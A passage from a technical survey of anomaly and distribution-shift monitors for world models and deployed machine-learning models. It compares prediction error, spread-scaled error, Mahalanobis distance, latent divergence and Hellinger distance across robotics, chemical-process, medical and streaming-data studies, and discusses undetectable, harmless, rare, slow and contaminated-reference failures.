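The scores differ most on the vague model. Dividing the error by the spread makes its misses look small, but NLL, latent divergence and H all penalise vagueness, even when the prediction is exactly right. An exact but vague prediction gets the same H as a sharp prediction that misses by 5.5 units, the same NLL as one that misses by 6.7, and the same latent divergence as one that misses by 10.8. The designer has to decide whether to treat a vague prediction as a fault or as an accurate report of uncertainty.

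### Plain prediction error

Domberg and Schildbach (2025), in *World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference*, monitored robots trained by reinforcement learning. The training method, DreamerV3, builds a world model that developers usually discard after training, but Domberg and Schildbach kept it running. At every step the model predicted the next 16 steps, and once those had passed, the monitor averaged the absolute differences between predicted and actual observations.

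They first changed the physics of two simulated tasks. When they raised gravity by 50%, a walking figure fell to its knees, and the error rose with each fall. When they tripled the gear ratio of a robot arm's elbow, the smoothed error rose from about 0.4 to about 1.0. But it had reached about 1.5 earlier in the run, while the arm was fetching a ball and nothing was wrong. A threshold high enough to allow for the fetching would have missed the change to the elbow.

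They also flew a 600-gram quadcopter around a one-metre square, in simulation and in reality, and hit the real one with a broomstick. In simulation, the error rose from below 0.25 to above 0.5 when a sudden force hit the quadcopter. On the real quadcopter, the error fluctuated more in normal flight because the model had learned from an imperfect simulator, but it still peaked when the broomstick hit and then fell back.

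Domberg and Schildbach show individual runs rather than detection rates. Some of the changes they tested were indistinguishable from noise in the average error, though single variables often deviated noticeably. A global change, such as one in gravity, tended to spread small errors over many variables, while a local fault produced large errors in a few. They also warn that the error isn't a direct measure of safety, since a car can easily correct an error along the road but a sideways error is more dangerous.

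### Should the monitor divide by the spread?

The fetching arm is one reason to consider dividing the prediction error by the predicted spread. If the world model predicted a wider spread while the arm was reaching for the ball, the scaled error would have peaked less then. Two 2026 studies tested this scaling and got opposite results, though both effects were small.

In *Adaptive World-Models for Anomaly Recognition (AWARE)*, Beddow, Mavroghenis and colleagues (2026) monitored a robotic crane from outside, as a port might have to if its old machinery has no sensors or security rules block access to them. Five people drove the crane on 240 runs. Eighty runs were normal, 40 included a blow to the load or its cable, and in 120 one of the three motors ran at 75%, 50%, 25% or 0% of its proper speed. The world model learned entirely in simulation and gave a mean and a standard deviation for each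 quantity it predicted.

The monitor divides each prediction error by the predicted standard deviation, averages over 20 steps (one second), and takes the Mahalanobis distance of the result from ten normal runs. A second score applies the same distance to a latent estimate of the crane's hidden properties, such as motor strength. The monitor raises an alarm if either score exceeds its threshold.

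The results are in average precision (AP), the precision averaged over the range of detection rates. A random signal scores 0.17. The first column of figures comes from motion-capture cameras and motor sensors, and the second from ordinary cameras, which are much noisier.

| Score | Low noise | High noise |
|---|---|---|
| Scaled prediction error | 0.87 | 0.46 |
| Estimate of the crane's properties | 0.76 | 0.69 |
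| Either one | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| Best competing method | 0.90 | 0.61 |

The prediction error detected the blows better. The estimate of the crane's properties was better at detecting mild motor faults, probably because it averages out noise over a 64-step history. With the noisy cameras, the estimate also identified the weak motor in 88% of cases, which neither an error score alone nor H can do.

For the prediction error alone, in a version of the model with a recurrent network, dividing by the spread raised AP from 0.88 to 0.90 with low noise and from 0.55 to 0.59 with high noise. Changing the reference distance from Euclidean to Mahalanobis had a larger effect, raising AP across the versions of the method from 0.83 to 0.92 with low noise and from 0.67 to 0.77 with high noise. Dividing each quantity by its own standard deviation, without accounting for correlations, gave 0.92 and 0.75, so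 most of that gain came from putting the quantities on the same scale.

Fixing one of the world model's inputs had a larger effect than the division. This input is an estimate of the crane's properties, and Beddow and colleagues held it at its normal value. When they let it follow the latest estimate, AP for the prediction error fell from 0.90 to 0.81 with low noise. A model that keeps adjusting to a weak motor predicts the motor's behavior well, so its errors shrink and the fault is harder to detect. All the results come from one crane, and Beddow and colleagues expect false alarms if normal conditions change after the reference runs.

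*Can Predicted Dynamics Exist in the Physical World?* (Or, 2026) reports that dividing by the spread made detection slightly worse. The data come from PushT, a benchmark in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block across a table. The monitor uses only the pusher's position and the goal positions sent to the pusher, and it checks a planned sequence of 32 moves (3.2 seconds) before the robot carries it out.

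Five small networks, trained from different starting points, each predict the next position. The transition error is the largest one-step gap between their average prediction and the planned position. The scaled version divides each gap by the sum of the standard deviation of the five predictions and a small constant, which avoids dividing by almost zero. The combined score is the maximum of the scaled gap and two measures of how abruptly the positions and goals change, each divided by a reference level.

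Or compared 700 normal sequences with 5,250 altered ones, made using six kinds of alteration at five strengths each. The alterations included a smooth bump in the positions and a reversal of six consecutive goals.

| Score | AUC |
|---|---|
| Transition error | 0.982 |
| Transition error divided by spread | 0.972 |
| Combined maximum | 0.957 |
| Spread of the five predictions alone | 0.828 |
| Abruptness of the positions alone | 0.592 |

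The combined maximum did worse than the scaled error alone because the extra measures can raise a normal sequence's score more than an altered one's. Or recommends logging such measures for diagnosis and leaving them out of the trigger.

Dividing by the spread may have hurt because the five networks disagreed more on altered sequences, as the row for the spread alone shows. A larger spread was itself a sign of trouble, so dividing by it reduced the score where it should have been highest. A standard deviation from five values is also imprecise, with a typical error of about 35%. The crane's model instead learned its spread directly by training on NLL.

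The PushT result is weak evidence for plain error in general. Every alteration changed either the positions or the goals but not both, creating a mismatch that a transition error detects. Or acknowledges this. The study also has only one run, with dependent sequences, so a gap of 0.01 may not replicate.

### Mahalanobis distance on a network's features

A monitor can also check whether the network's internal features resemble those from normal runs, without making a prediction. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) does this for robot policies that turn images and instructions into movements, and compares the Mahalanobis distance with two methods that need an extra network. One of them, logpZO, learns to turn random noise into normal features, then runs the process backwards on a new feature and scores it by the size of the resulting noise. *VLA-FAIL* recommends the Mahalanobis distance as a default because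 it needs no further training and is much simpler to build. *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures* (2026) tests logpZO on a two-armed robot, along with other scores such as the world model's prediction error in latent space and an autoencoder's reconstruction error.

*World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026) compared several scores on one world model by using them to sort episodes into successes, known failures and cases unlike the training data. The Mahalanobis distance caught every case unlike the training data but tended to overfit its calibration set. Latent prediction error, with a threshold at the 90% quantile, classified about 91% of all episodes correctly. Reconstruction error was among the worst scores because the model was originally trained on reconstruction and could reconstruct even a video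 of a failure well.

### Latent divergence without a tuned threshold

In *Novelty Detection in Reinforcement Learning with World Models*, Zollicoffer, Eaton and colleagues (2025) detected changes in the rules of a game or simulation. Their world model, DreamerV2, predicts the latent state from the history alone, then estimates it again from the history and the new image. The score is the divergence between the prediction and the estimate.

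Instead of choosing a threshold, they compute two more guesses by giving the model an empty history, one with the new image and one without it. The monitor raises an alarm when

gap to the history-only guess + gap to the image-only guess > gap to the guess with neither

Each gap is a Kullback–Leibler divergence from the full estimate. In familiar surroundings, the guess from history alone and the guess from the image alone are both close to the full estimate, so the left side is small. For example, gaps of 0.5 and 1.5 on the left and 6 on the right raise no alarm. If cars in a game suddenly become invisible, the gap for the history-only guess may rise to 7, which triggers the alarm.

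They trained agents in simple grid worlds, Atari games and simulated robots, then changed the environments. They compared their method with a tuned reconstruction score and with RIQN, an ensemble of predictors whose errors feed a CUSUM test. Some of the AUC figures follow, including two of the cases where the method did poorly.

| Change | Latent divergence | Reconstruction | RIQN |
|---|---|---|---|
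| Freeway, invisible cars | over 0.99 | over 0.99 | 0.94 |
| Kangaroo, floors swapped | 0.79 | 0.28 | 0.54 |
| Humanoid robot, strong sensor noise | over 0.99 | 0.37 | 0.98 |
| Walking robot, weak sensor noise | 0.57 | 0.41 | 0.88 |
| Four-legged robot, more damping | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.49 |

In every unchanged environment, the latent method's false alarm rate was at most 1%, while RIQN's averaged 31% on the Atari games and 28% on the simulated robots. But none of the three methods could detect the change in damping, and the latent method did no better than guessing there.

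A gap in training can also look like a change in the world. In one grid world, the agent always started to the left of a door during training and never saw the door's other side. The latent method's accuracy in recognising a disabled goal was 0.49, because it also reacted to the unfamiliar view of the door. Training the agent from both sides of the door raised the accuracy to 0.91.

Zollicoffer and colleagues suggest trying divergences that are true metrics, such as Jensen–Shannon or Wasserstein. H is also a metric, but it would saturate here. DreamerV2's latent state consists of 32 categorical variables, and if each has a BC of 0.95, their joint H is 0.90. The Kullback–Leibler divergence adds up across independent variables and doesn't level off.

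### H against the other scores

No published test appears to compare H with these scores on the same world model and data. The closest comparisons are in chemical engineering and medicine.

Harrou, Madakyaru and Sun, in *Improved nonlinear fault detection strategy based on the Hellinger distance metric*, combined H with partial least squares (PLS) regression to monitor a chemical reactor. PLS monitoring usually uses the squared prediction error and Hotelling's T², a squared Mahalanobis distance. Ramakrishna Kini, Harrou and colleagues (2024), in *PLS-based hellinger distance method for fault detection in chemical engineering systems*, computed H between the PLS model's errors in normal running and its recent errors. This method outperformed conventional PLS monitoring on two simulated processes with biased, frozen and drifting sensors. Ramakrishna Kini, Harrou and colleagues (2025) added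 noise filtering in *Noise-resilient process fault detection via multi-scale pls and distribution monitoring metrics*, and the average F1 was above 98% even in heavy noise.

The 2024 paper criticises the conventional scores for using only the latest observations, and this limitation may account for much of H's advantage. Suppose a fault shifts the mean of a model's errors by 0.3 standard deviations, and every monitor has a 5% false alarm rate. A test on the latest error alone detects the shift on 6% of readings. H from a ten-bin histogram of 100 errors detects it about half the time, and the plain average of the same 100 errors detects it 85% of the time. H does better than the average when the errors spread out but their mean stays the same.

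*Deep Modeling of Non-Gaussian Aleatoric Uncertainty* (2024) warns that a histogram of errors also mixes situations that the model should distinguish. Suppose a motor's errors have a standard deviation of 1 on smooth ground and 5 on rough ground, and the vehicle spends half its time on each. If the model swaps the two standard deviations, the pooled prediction is unchanged and H is 0 apart from chance, but the average NLL rises from 2.2 to 8.0. The paper therefore reports H together with NLL, and calls NLL the best measure for comparing probabilistic models.

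The most direct comparison of H with other distances is by Chen, Lu and colleagues (2020), in *Anomaly Detection in EEG Signals*. They used six measures to compare the frequency spectra of brain recordings with 30 normal templates. H and the Bhattacharyya distance did best, with accuracies of 0.917 on the group's own recordings and 0.967 on a public set. Symmetric Kullback–Leibler and the Kolmogorov distance came next on the example they show in detail, and Euclidean distance and correlation came last. But each test used only 30 recordings and compared spectra with templates, not a model's predictions with its data.

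For a world model, the mathematics is more informative than these tests. When the model predicts one normally distributed quantity and the spreads stay constant, all the scores in the motor table have the same AUC, just as H and NIS do. H can do better or worse than the others only when the spread varies, the distributions aren't normal, or the model predicts several quantities.

Where the spread varies, the crane and PushT results suggest opposite outcomes for H. With the noisy cameras, a wide spread was a reason to discount an error, so H would probably have done worse than the scaled error because it penalises vague predictions. On PushT, a wide spread was itself a sign of trouble, so H might have done better than the scaled error. Running H on either data set would test this with little extra computation, since both studies already compute a predicted mean and a spread for every step.

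## Where the monitor fails

Some faults do not change the data that a monitor compares, so changing the score or the threshold cannot reveal them. Suppose a model predicts an illness from symptoms. Last year 30% of a clinic's patients arrived with a cough and fever, and 20% of those had the illness. This year 30% again arrive with a cough and fever, but most have a different virus and only 5% have the illness. The distribution of symptoms is the same in both years, and so is the distribution of the model's predictions, because the model makes the same prediction from the same symptoms. H is therefore 0 for both, apart from chance variation, even though the model now overstates these patients' risk fourfold.

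### Changes that leave the readings alone

*Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (Sanderink, 2026) proves a general version of this limit. If the inputs have the same joint distribution before and after a change, so does every score computed from them. A threshold that flags 1% of normal windows then also flags 1% of abnormal windows, and the AUC is 0.5. This is why the Hellinger detector needed class labels to detect the rotating checkerboard.

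Sanderink tested whether a score that pools estimates of a classifier's error on each image could detect changes in sets of 10,000 images. The score had an AUC of 0.955 when the images were corrupted, but 0.500, no better than chance, when only the labels changed. The same weakness appeared in practice with a model that ranks up to 100 US shares. The average correlation between its rankings and the returns over the next 90 days fell to about −0.07 in 2021, while market volatility stayed unremarkable. The pooled score distinguished bad days from good ones with an AUC of only about 0.55. A score based on the model's recent results reached 0.72, but it requires waiting for the returns.

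The motor monitor is better able to detect a poor fit, because the next power reading is the outcome that the model predicted. If a heavier load changes how much power a given speed needs, the predictions become less accurate and H rises. But the monitor can detect only changes that affect its measurements. Worn brake pads change neither steering nor motor power until the vehicle brakes.

The only general remedy is to obtain some outcomes. In the clinic, H computed on symptoms and diagnoses together would be 0.09, and about 300 diagnosed patients would be enough to detect the change with a 2.5% chance of each kind of error. Oda (2026), in *What Changed?*, uses outcomes more systematically by splitting the Jensen–Shannon divergence between two windows into two parts. The first part measures how far the inputs have moved, and roughly corresponds to H on the inputs alone. The second measures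 how far the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed, and is exactly 0 if it hasn't.

Oda compared this monitor with others on artificial streams of 20,000 records that changed halfway through. A detector that used only the inputs missed every change in the relation between inputs and labels. Oda's monitor missed none and raised no false alarms in 40 runs, but it took 500 to 1,650 records to respond. Late labels add directly to that delay. When labels arrived 1,000 records late, the monitor detected a changed relation 2,300 records after the change instead of 1,300.

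The monitor misses a few changes only because it compares the wrong windows. Ditzler and Polikar give an example in which two clusters trade places, and *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) includes a similar one. In both, comparing the first window with the last shows almost no change. Comparing each window with the previous one can track the movement if the steps are large enough to distinguish from chance.

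### Changes that do no harm

The monitor can also raise an alarm about a change that leaves the model as accurate as before. If a hospital replaces its scanner, the Hellinger distance for the scanner's name jumps to 1, but a model that never uses the name is unaffected.

Sethi and Kantardzic (2017), in *On the Reliable Detection of Concept Drift from Streaming Unlabeled Data*, class Ditzler and Polikar's detector with methods that flag any change in the inputs, whatever its effect. They give an example where the same shift leaves one classifier's accuracy unchanged but greatly reduces another's, because the two learned different boundaries from the same data. No distance between input distributions can distinguish these cases, because it is computed without the classifier. Sethi and Kantardzic instead track the share of records near the classifier's boundary, where it is least certain.

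Harmless alarms cost money when someone has to label new data to check them. Singh warns that they can also cause alarm fatigue, in which engineers start to ignore the alerts or switch them off.

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) describes a method meant to detect only harmful changes, without waiting for labels. The method trains a second model to estimate the first model's error on each record. The estimates can be poor, as long as they usually rank large errors above small ones. The monitor tracks the share of records whose estimated error exceeds a cut-off, and raises an alarm if that share ever rises by more than chance would explain.

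The limit on false alarms depends on the assumption that, in operation, the share of records with a small true error but a high estimated one does not rise above its earlier level. Amoukou and colleagues found only slight violations of this assumption in their tests. On artificial shifts in four data sets, the method caught 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were for harmless ones. Averaging the estimated errors instead caught 67% of the harmful shifts, and 41% of the alarms were for harmless ones.

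The monitor did worse on real shifts. Amoukou and colleagues trained an income model for each US state on 2014 census data, then applied each model to other states and to years up to 2018. Only 2% of the monitor's alarms were for harmless shifts, but it caught just 48% of the harmful ones. The estimated error is a function of the inputs, so Sanderink's limit applies to it in full.

*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* draws many versions of a classifier's last layer, all plausible given the training data. It records how often the deployed model disagrees with the version that differs most from it. If new inputs raise that disagreement above its normal range, the training data no longer determine the right answer, and the monitor raises an alarm.

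A model trained on hospital records from before 2018 lost little accuracy in later years, and the monitor rarely raised an alarm. When the patients were much older than those in training, accuracy fell and the monitor responded. The monitor was erratic on small samples. On heart-disease data from other hospitals, it detected 38% of the harmful shifts with 10 patients, 25% with 20 and 69% with 50, with standard deviations of 19 to 33 percentage points across ten runs.

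Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, argue that guarantees made without any labels need assumptions that are hard to check, and that a few true labels make those assumptions unnecessary. An auxiliary model guesses the missing labels, and the true labels correct its bias, so the estimated error rate is right on average however bad the guesses are. Suppose the guessed labels give an error rate of 10% on the unlabelled records. On the labelled records, the rate is 8% by the guessed labels and 14% by the true ones. The guesses understate the error by 6 points, so the corrected estimate is 16%.

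In an image test with one labelled and 15 unlabelled images per step, the average error passed the tolerated level at step 600. A monitor that used both kinds of image raised an alarm at about step 760, one that used only the labelled images did so at about step 800, and one without labels never did. Adding the unlabelled images shortened the delay only modestly, but even one label per step seems to help a lot. Zhang and colleagues allowed a 25% chance of ever raising a false alarm, which is more than many operators would accept, and a stricter limit would lengthen the delays.

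### Rare events

The monitor can miss an event that the model wrongly treats as impossible. Suppose a model gives an event a probability of 0 when its true probability is 0.0001 per reading, and the model is otherwise exact. The Bhattacharyya coefficient (BC) is then the square root of 0.9999, and the Hellinger distance (H) is 0.007. A window of 1,000 readings in 31 bins has a typical H of about 0.06 from chance alone. About nine windows in ten don't contain the event, and one that does has a typical H of about 0.065, still under the 5% threshold of 0.074.

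At ten readings a second, this rare event happens about every 17 minutes. A histogram monitor with 31 bins would need roughly 110,000 readings, or three hours, to detect the mismatch reliably. That is too slow to be useful if the event is a person stepping in front of a vehicle.

Taking square roots enlarges small probabilities, as the speed examples showed, but chance variation in the other bins hides the effect of a rare event. The event can instead be tested separately from the histogram. If the model assigns it zero probability, one genuine occurrence refutes the model, and the negative log-likelihood at that reading is infinite.

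A count also works better than H when the event is merely becoming more common. Suppose its probability rises from 0.0001 to 0.001, so that the expected count in 10,000 readings goes from 1 to 10. An alarm at five or more detects the change 97% of the time, with a false alarm rate of 0.4%. H, computed on the same readings in 31 bins, detects it about 60% of the time, even with a 5% false alarm rate. However, counting requires someone to decide in advance which events to count.

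### Slow change

A monitor that keeps updating its reference can miss a drift of any size if the drift is gradual. If the average of a sensor's readings moves by 0.05 standard deviations from each window to the next, H between neighbouring windows is always 0.018. Chance alone typically gives 0.047 for two windows of 1,000 readings in ten bins, so the drift never shows. After 100 windows the average has moved by five standard deviations, and H between the first window and the last is about 0.98. Keeping a fixed reference beside the moving one reveals the drift, but ordinary seasonal changes will then set off alarms too.

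The monitor can also miss a change because the model adapts to it. *The Blind Spot Paradox* (2026) studies classifiers that learn from every record. They can recover from a change so fast that a detector that monitors their errors never accumulates enough evidence to raise an alarm. The tests covered only abrupt changes. One proposed remedy is to delay the updates while the detector accumulates evidence. The robotic crane's faults also became harder to detect when the world model adjusted to them.

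In *The Boiling Frog Threshold*, Hong (2026) tested gradual faults on four simulated walking robots. For each robot, Hong trained a network to predict the next sensor readings and used the squared prediction error as the score. After 300 normal steps, Hong added an offset to the velocity readings and increased it by a fixed amount each step. The tests covered 16 growth rates and three families of detector, which looked for unusually high error, unusually variable error, or errors above a high percentile of the normal ones.

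| Robot | Normal squared error | Growth rate at which detection begins | Fell before any alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-legged runner (HalfCheetah) | 0.163 | 0.0003 to 0.004 | no |
| One-legged hopper | 0.002 | 0.007 to 0.012 | yes |
| Two-legged walker | 0.095 | 0.0003 to 0.003 | sometimes |
| Four-legged robot (Ant) | 0.025 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | no |

The ranges cover different settings of the high-error detector. For every robot and detector, the detection rate jumped from about 0 to about 100% within a narrow band of growth rates. This threshold was almost the same for networks with 128, 512 and 1,024 units per layer. The hopper had the smallest normal error but the highest threshold, so a smaller normal error did not mean a more sensitive monitor.

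These limits are approximate. The drift lasted at most 700 steps, so a rate of 0.0003 produced an offset of at most 0.21, and a longer run might have revealed it. The walker's detectors also raised alarms in 12% to 44% of runs with almost no drift, so some of their apparent sensitivity came from false alarms.

Hong then made the offset vary as a sine wave with a period of 100 steps. No detector found it at any strength up to 0.5. A likely reason is that successive readings carry almost the same offset. If the network receives the shifted reading and predicts the next one, which is shifted by nearly as much, the prediction is off by at most about 0.03 at the greatest strength. Squared, that is 0.001, less than the normal error of every robot. Hong's explanation, that positive and negative deviations cancel, is less likely because squared errors don't cancel and the percentile detector compares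 each error directly with the normal range.

H computed for each reading inside a Kalman filter should also miss a slow sine wave. With constant spreads, H ranks readings exactly as the innovation does, and the filter's prediction follows a slowly moving offset just as Hong's network did, so the innovation stays small. H between a window of raw readings and a fixed reference does respond to the oscillation. A peak of two standard deviations widens the histogram and raises H to about 0.3.

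Both should still have a threshold, since any score has to rise above its own chance variation. Hong's numbers won't carry over, because they depend on the robot and the detector. The result about network size may not carry over either, because Hong's main detector divides by the normal variation of the error, whereas H uses the spread the model predicts, which might not shrink when the model improves.

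The hopper's falls matter most for safety. With a growth rate of 0.05, it fell on average 25 steps after the drift began, before any detector had responded. Hong estimated that the detectors needed about 50 steps of drifting data. The hopper was already fragile, falling in about half the runs with almost no drift. H computed over a window of readings also has to wait for data. H on single readings avoids the wait, but only if the offset makes individual predictions badly wrong. Fragile machines therefore need a second safeguard that does not depend on the monitor, such as a separate sensor or a lower speed limit.

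Error-based tests miss a slow change because the filter tracks it. The filter's estimate then includes the accumulated change, and Vaswani's statistic measures how improbable that estimate is under the model's long-range prediction.

The motor filter shows how much it helps to compare the filter's estimate with a prediction made without any readings. When the true power climbs by 0.5 units per reading, NIS barely responds, but after 100 readings the estimate is 49 units above the start. The unchanged model predicts no change on average from the start, with a standard deviation of 11, so the estimate is more than four standard deviations away. H between the filter's distribution and the model's prediction is 0.997, though it would be 0.68 even if their means were equal, because their spreads differ.

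Vaswani's method has the reverse weakness. It can miss a sudden change because the filter loses track and the statistic is computed from its wrong estimate. Vaswani proved that the error of the statistic is bounded by a quantity that grows with the likelihood scores, so when one test fails, the other tends to work. In simulations, the new statistic detected slow changes faster, while the error-based tests detected sudden ones much faster. Vaswani recommends running both and raising an alarm if either exceeds its threshold, which adds some false alarms.

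*Anomaly Detection based on Information-Theoretic Measures and Particle Filtering Algorithms* instead monitors ageing batteries using the entropy of a particle filter's state estimate, a measure of how spread out the particles are. Entropy rises suddenly or steadily when the battery model no longer follows the measurements.

### A bad starting point

A monitor treats any fault in its reference data as normal. Suppose a motor was already stalling 5% of the time when someone recorded the reference histogram, and all the stalled readings fall in one bin. As long as it keeps stalling at that rate, H differs from 0 only by chance. If a mechanic then repairs the motor, H rises to 0.16, well above the 5% threshold of 0.046 for 1,000 readings in ten bins, so the monitor flags the repair as a fault.

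Contamination also makes a threshold taken from held-out scores too high. If 2% of those scores come from faults and are higher than all the others, a threshold meant to give 1% false alarms falls in the middle of the faulty scores. The monitor then misses about half of all similar faults, though normal readings never raise an alarm.

Hong's detectors also assume that the first 300 steps of each run are free of faults. Regular retraining can make this worse, because a fault that the monitor missed becomes part of the next reference. The method based on disagreement avoids some of this risk by never retraining during operation. It is impossible to prove from the reference alone that it is free of faults, so the best check is an outside source, such as a maintenance record, the manufacturer's figures or a second machine. Comparing early and late parts of the recording finds faults that began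 partway through, but not faults present from the start.

A wrong noise assumption similarly distorts the evidence distribution. The motor filter assumes a sensor standard deviation of 3. If the true value is 6, readings exceed the 5% threshold on NIS about 29% of the time, even if the model is correct. If the true value is 1, they exceed it about 0.02% of the time. An innovation must then reach 7.1 units to raise an alarm, although 95% of normal innovations are below 3.7.

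When the spreads are constant, a threshold taken from held-out scores corrects either mistake, because H still ranks the readings correctly. A single threshold fails when the noise varies. With a camera that is precise by day and poor at night, it gives too many alarms in the dark and too few in daylight. CUSUM had a related problem on Hong's robots. It assumes that normal errors behave the same way throughout, but they didn't, and it raised false alarms in over 95% of the runs without drift.

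These failures are all accidental, but someone who knows the score and the threshold could also make deliberate changes small enough to keep the score below the threshold. A fit monitor should therefore not be the only protection against tampering.

### What an alarm leaves open

When H rises because of real drift, the operator still has to find out what happened. Hinder and colleagues treat whether drift occurred, how large it is, where in the data it lies and what it consists of as separate questions. A single H shows whether drift occurred and roughly how large it is. Computing H for each feature helps locate the drift but may not identify its cause, because a damaged sensor, a changed environment and a failing motor can all change the same histogram.

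Even below its saturation level, H is a poor guide to how serious a change is. Moving a fifth of the readings into a previously empty bin gives an H of 0.32, whether the new readings come from a harmless cruising speed or a wheel losing its grip.

The right response to an alarm depends on its cause. Oda tested this by comparing policies for acting on alarms. When the relation between inputs and outcomes changed, retraining raised accuracy from 0.867 to 0.917 on one stream and from 0.604 to 0.862 on another. When only the inputs changed, on a third stream, retraining used 2,000 labels and raised accuracy from 0.894 to 0.896. A policy that retrained only after the first kind of change did as well on the first two streams and used no labels on the third. The streams were artificial, with one clean change each, whereas real changes often combine both kinds.

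Oda's monitor has a separate output for windows whose inputs barely overlap, which is also what an H near 1 on the inputs indicates. No comparison can show whether the relation between inputs and outcomes has changed, because the old data contain hardly any cases like the new ones. Retraining on whatever has arrived so far may be premature, and the operator should first collect outcomes for the new conditions.
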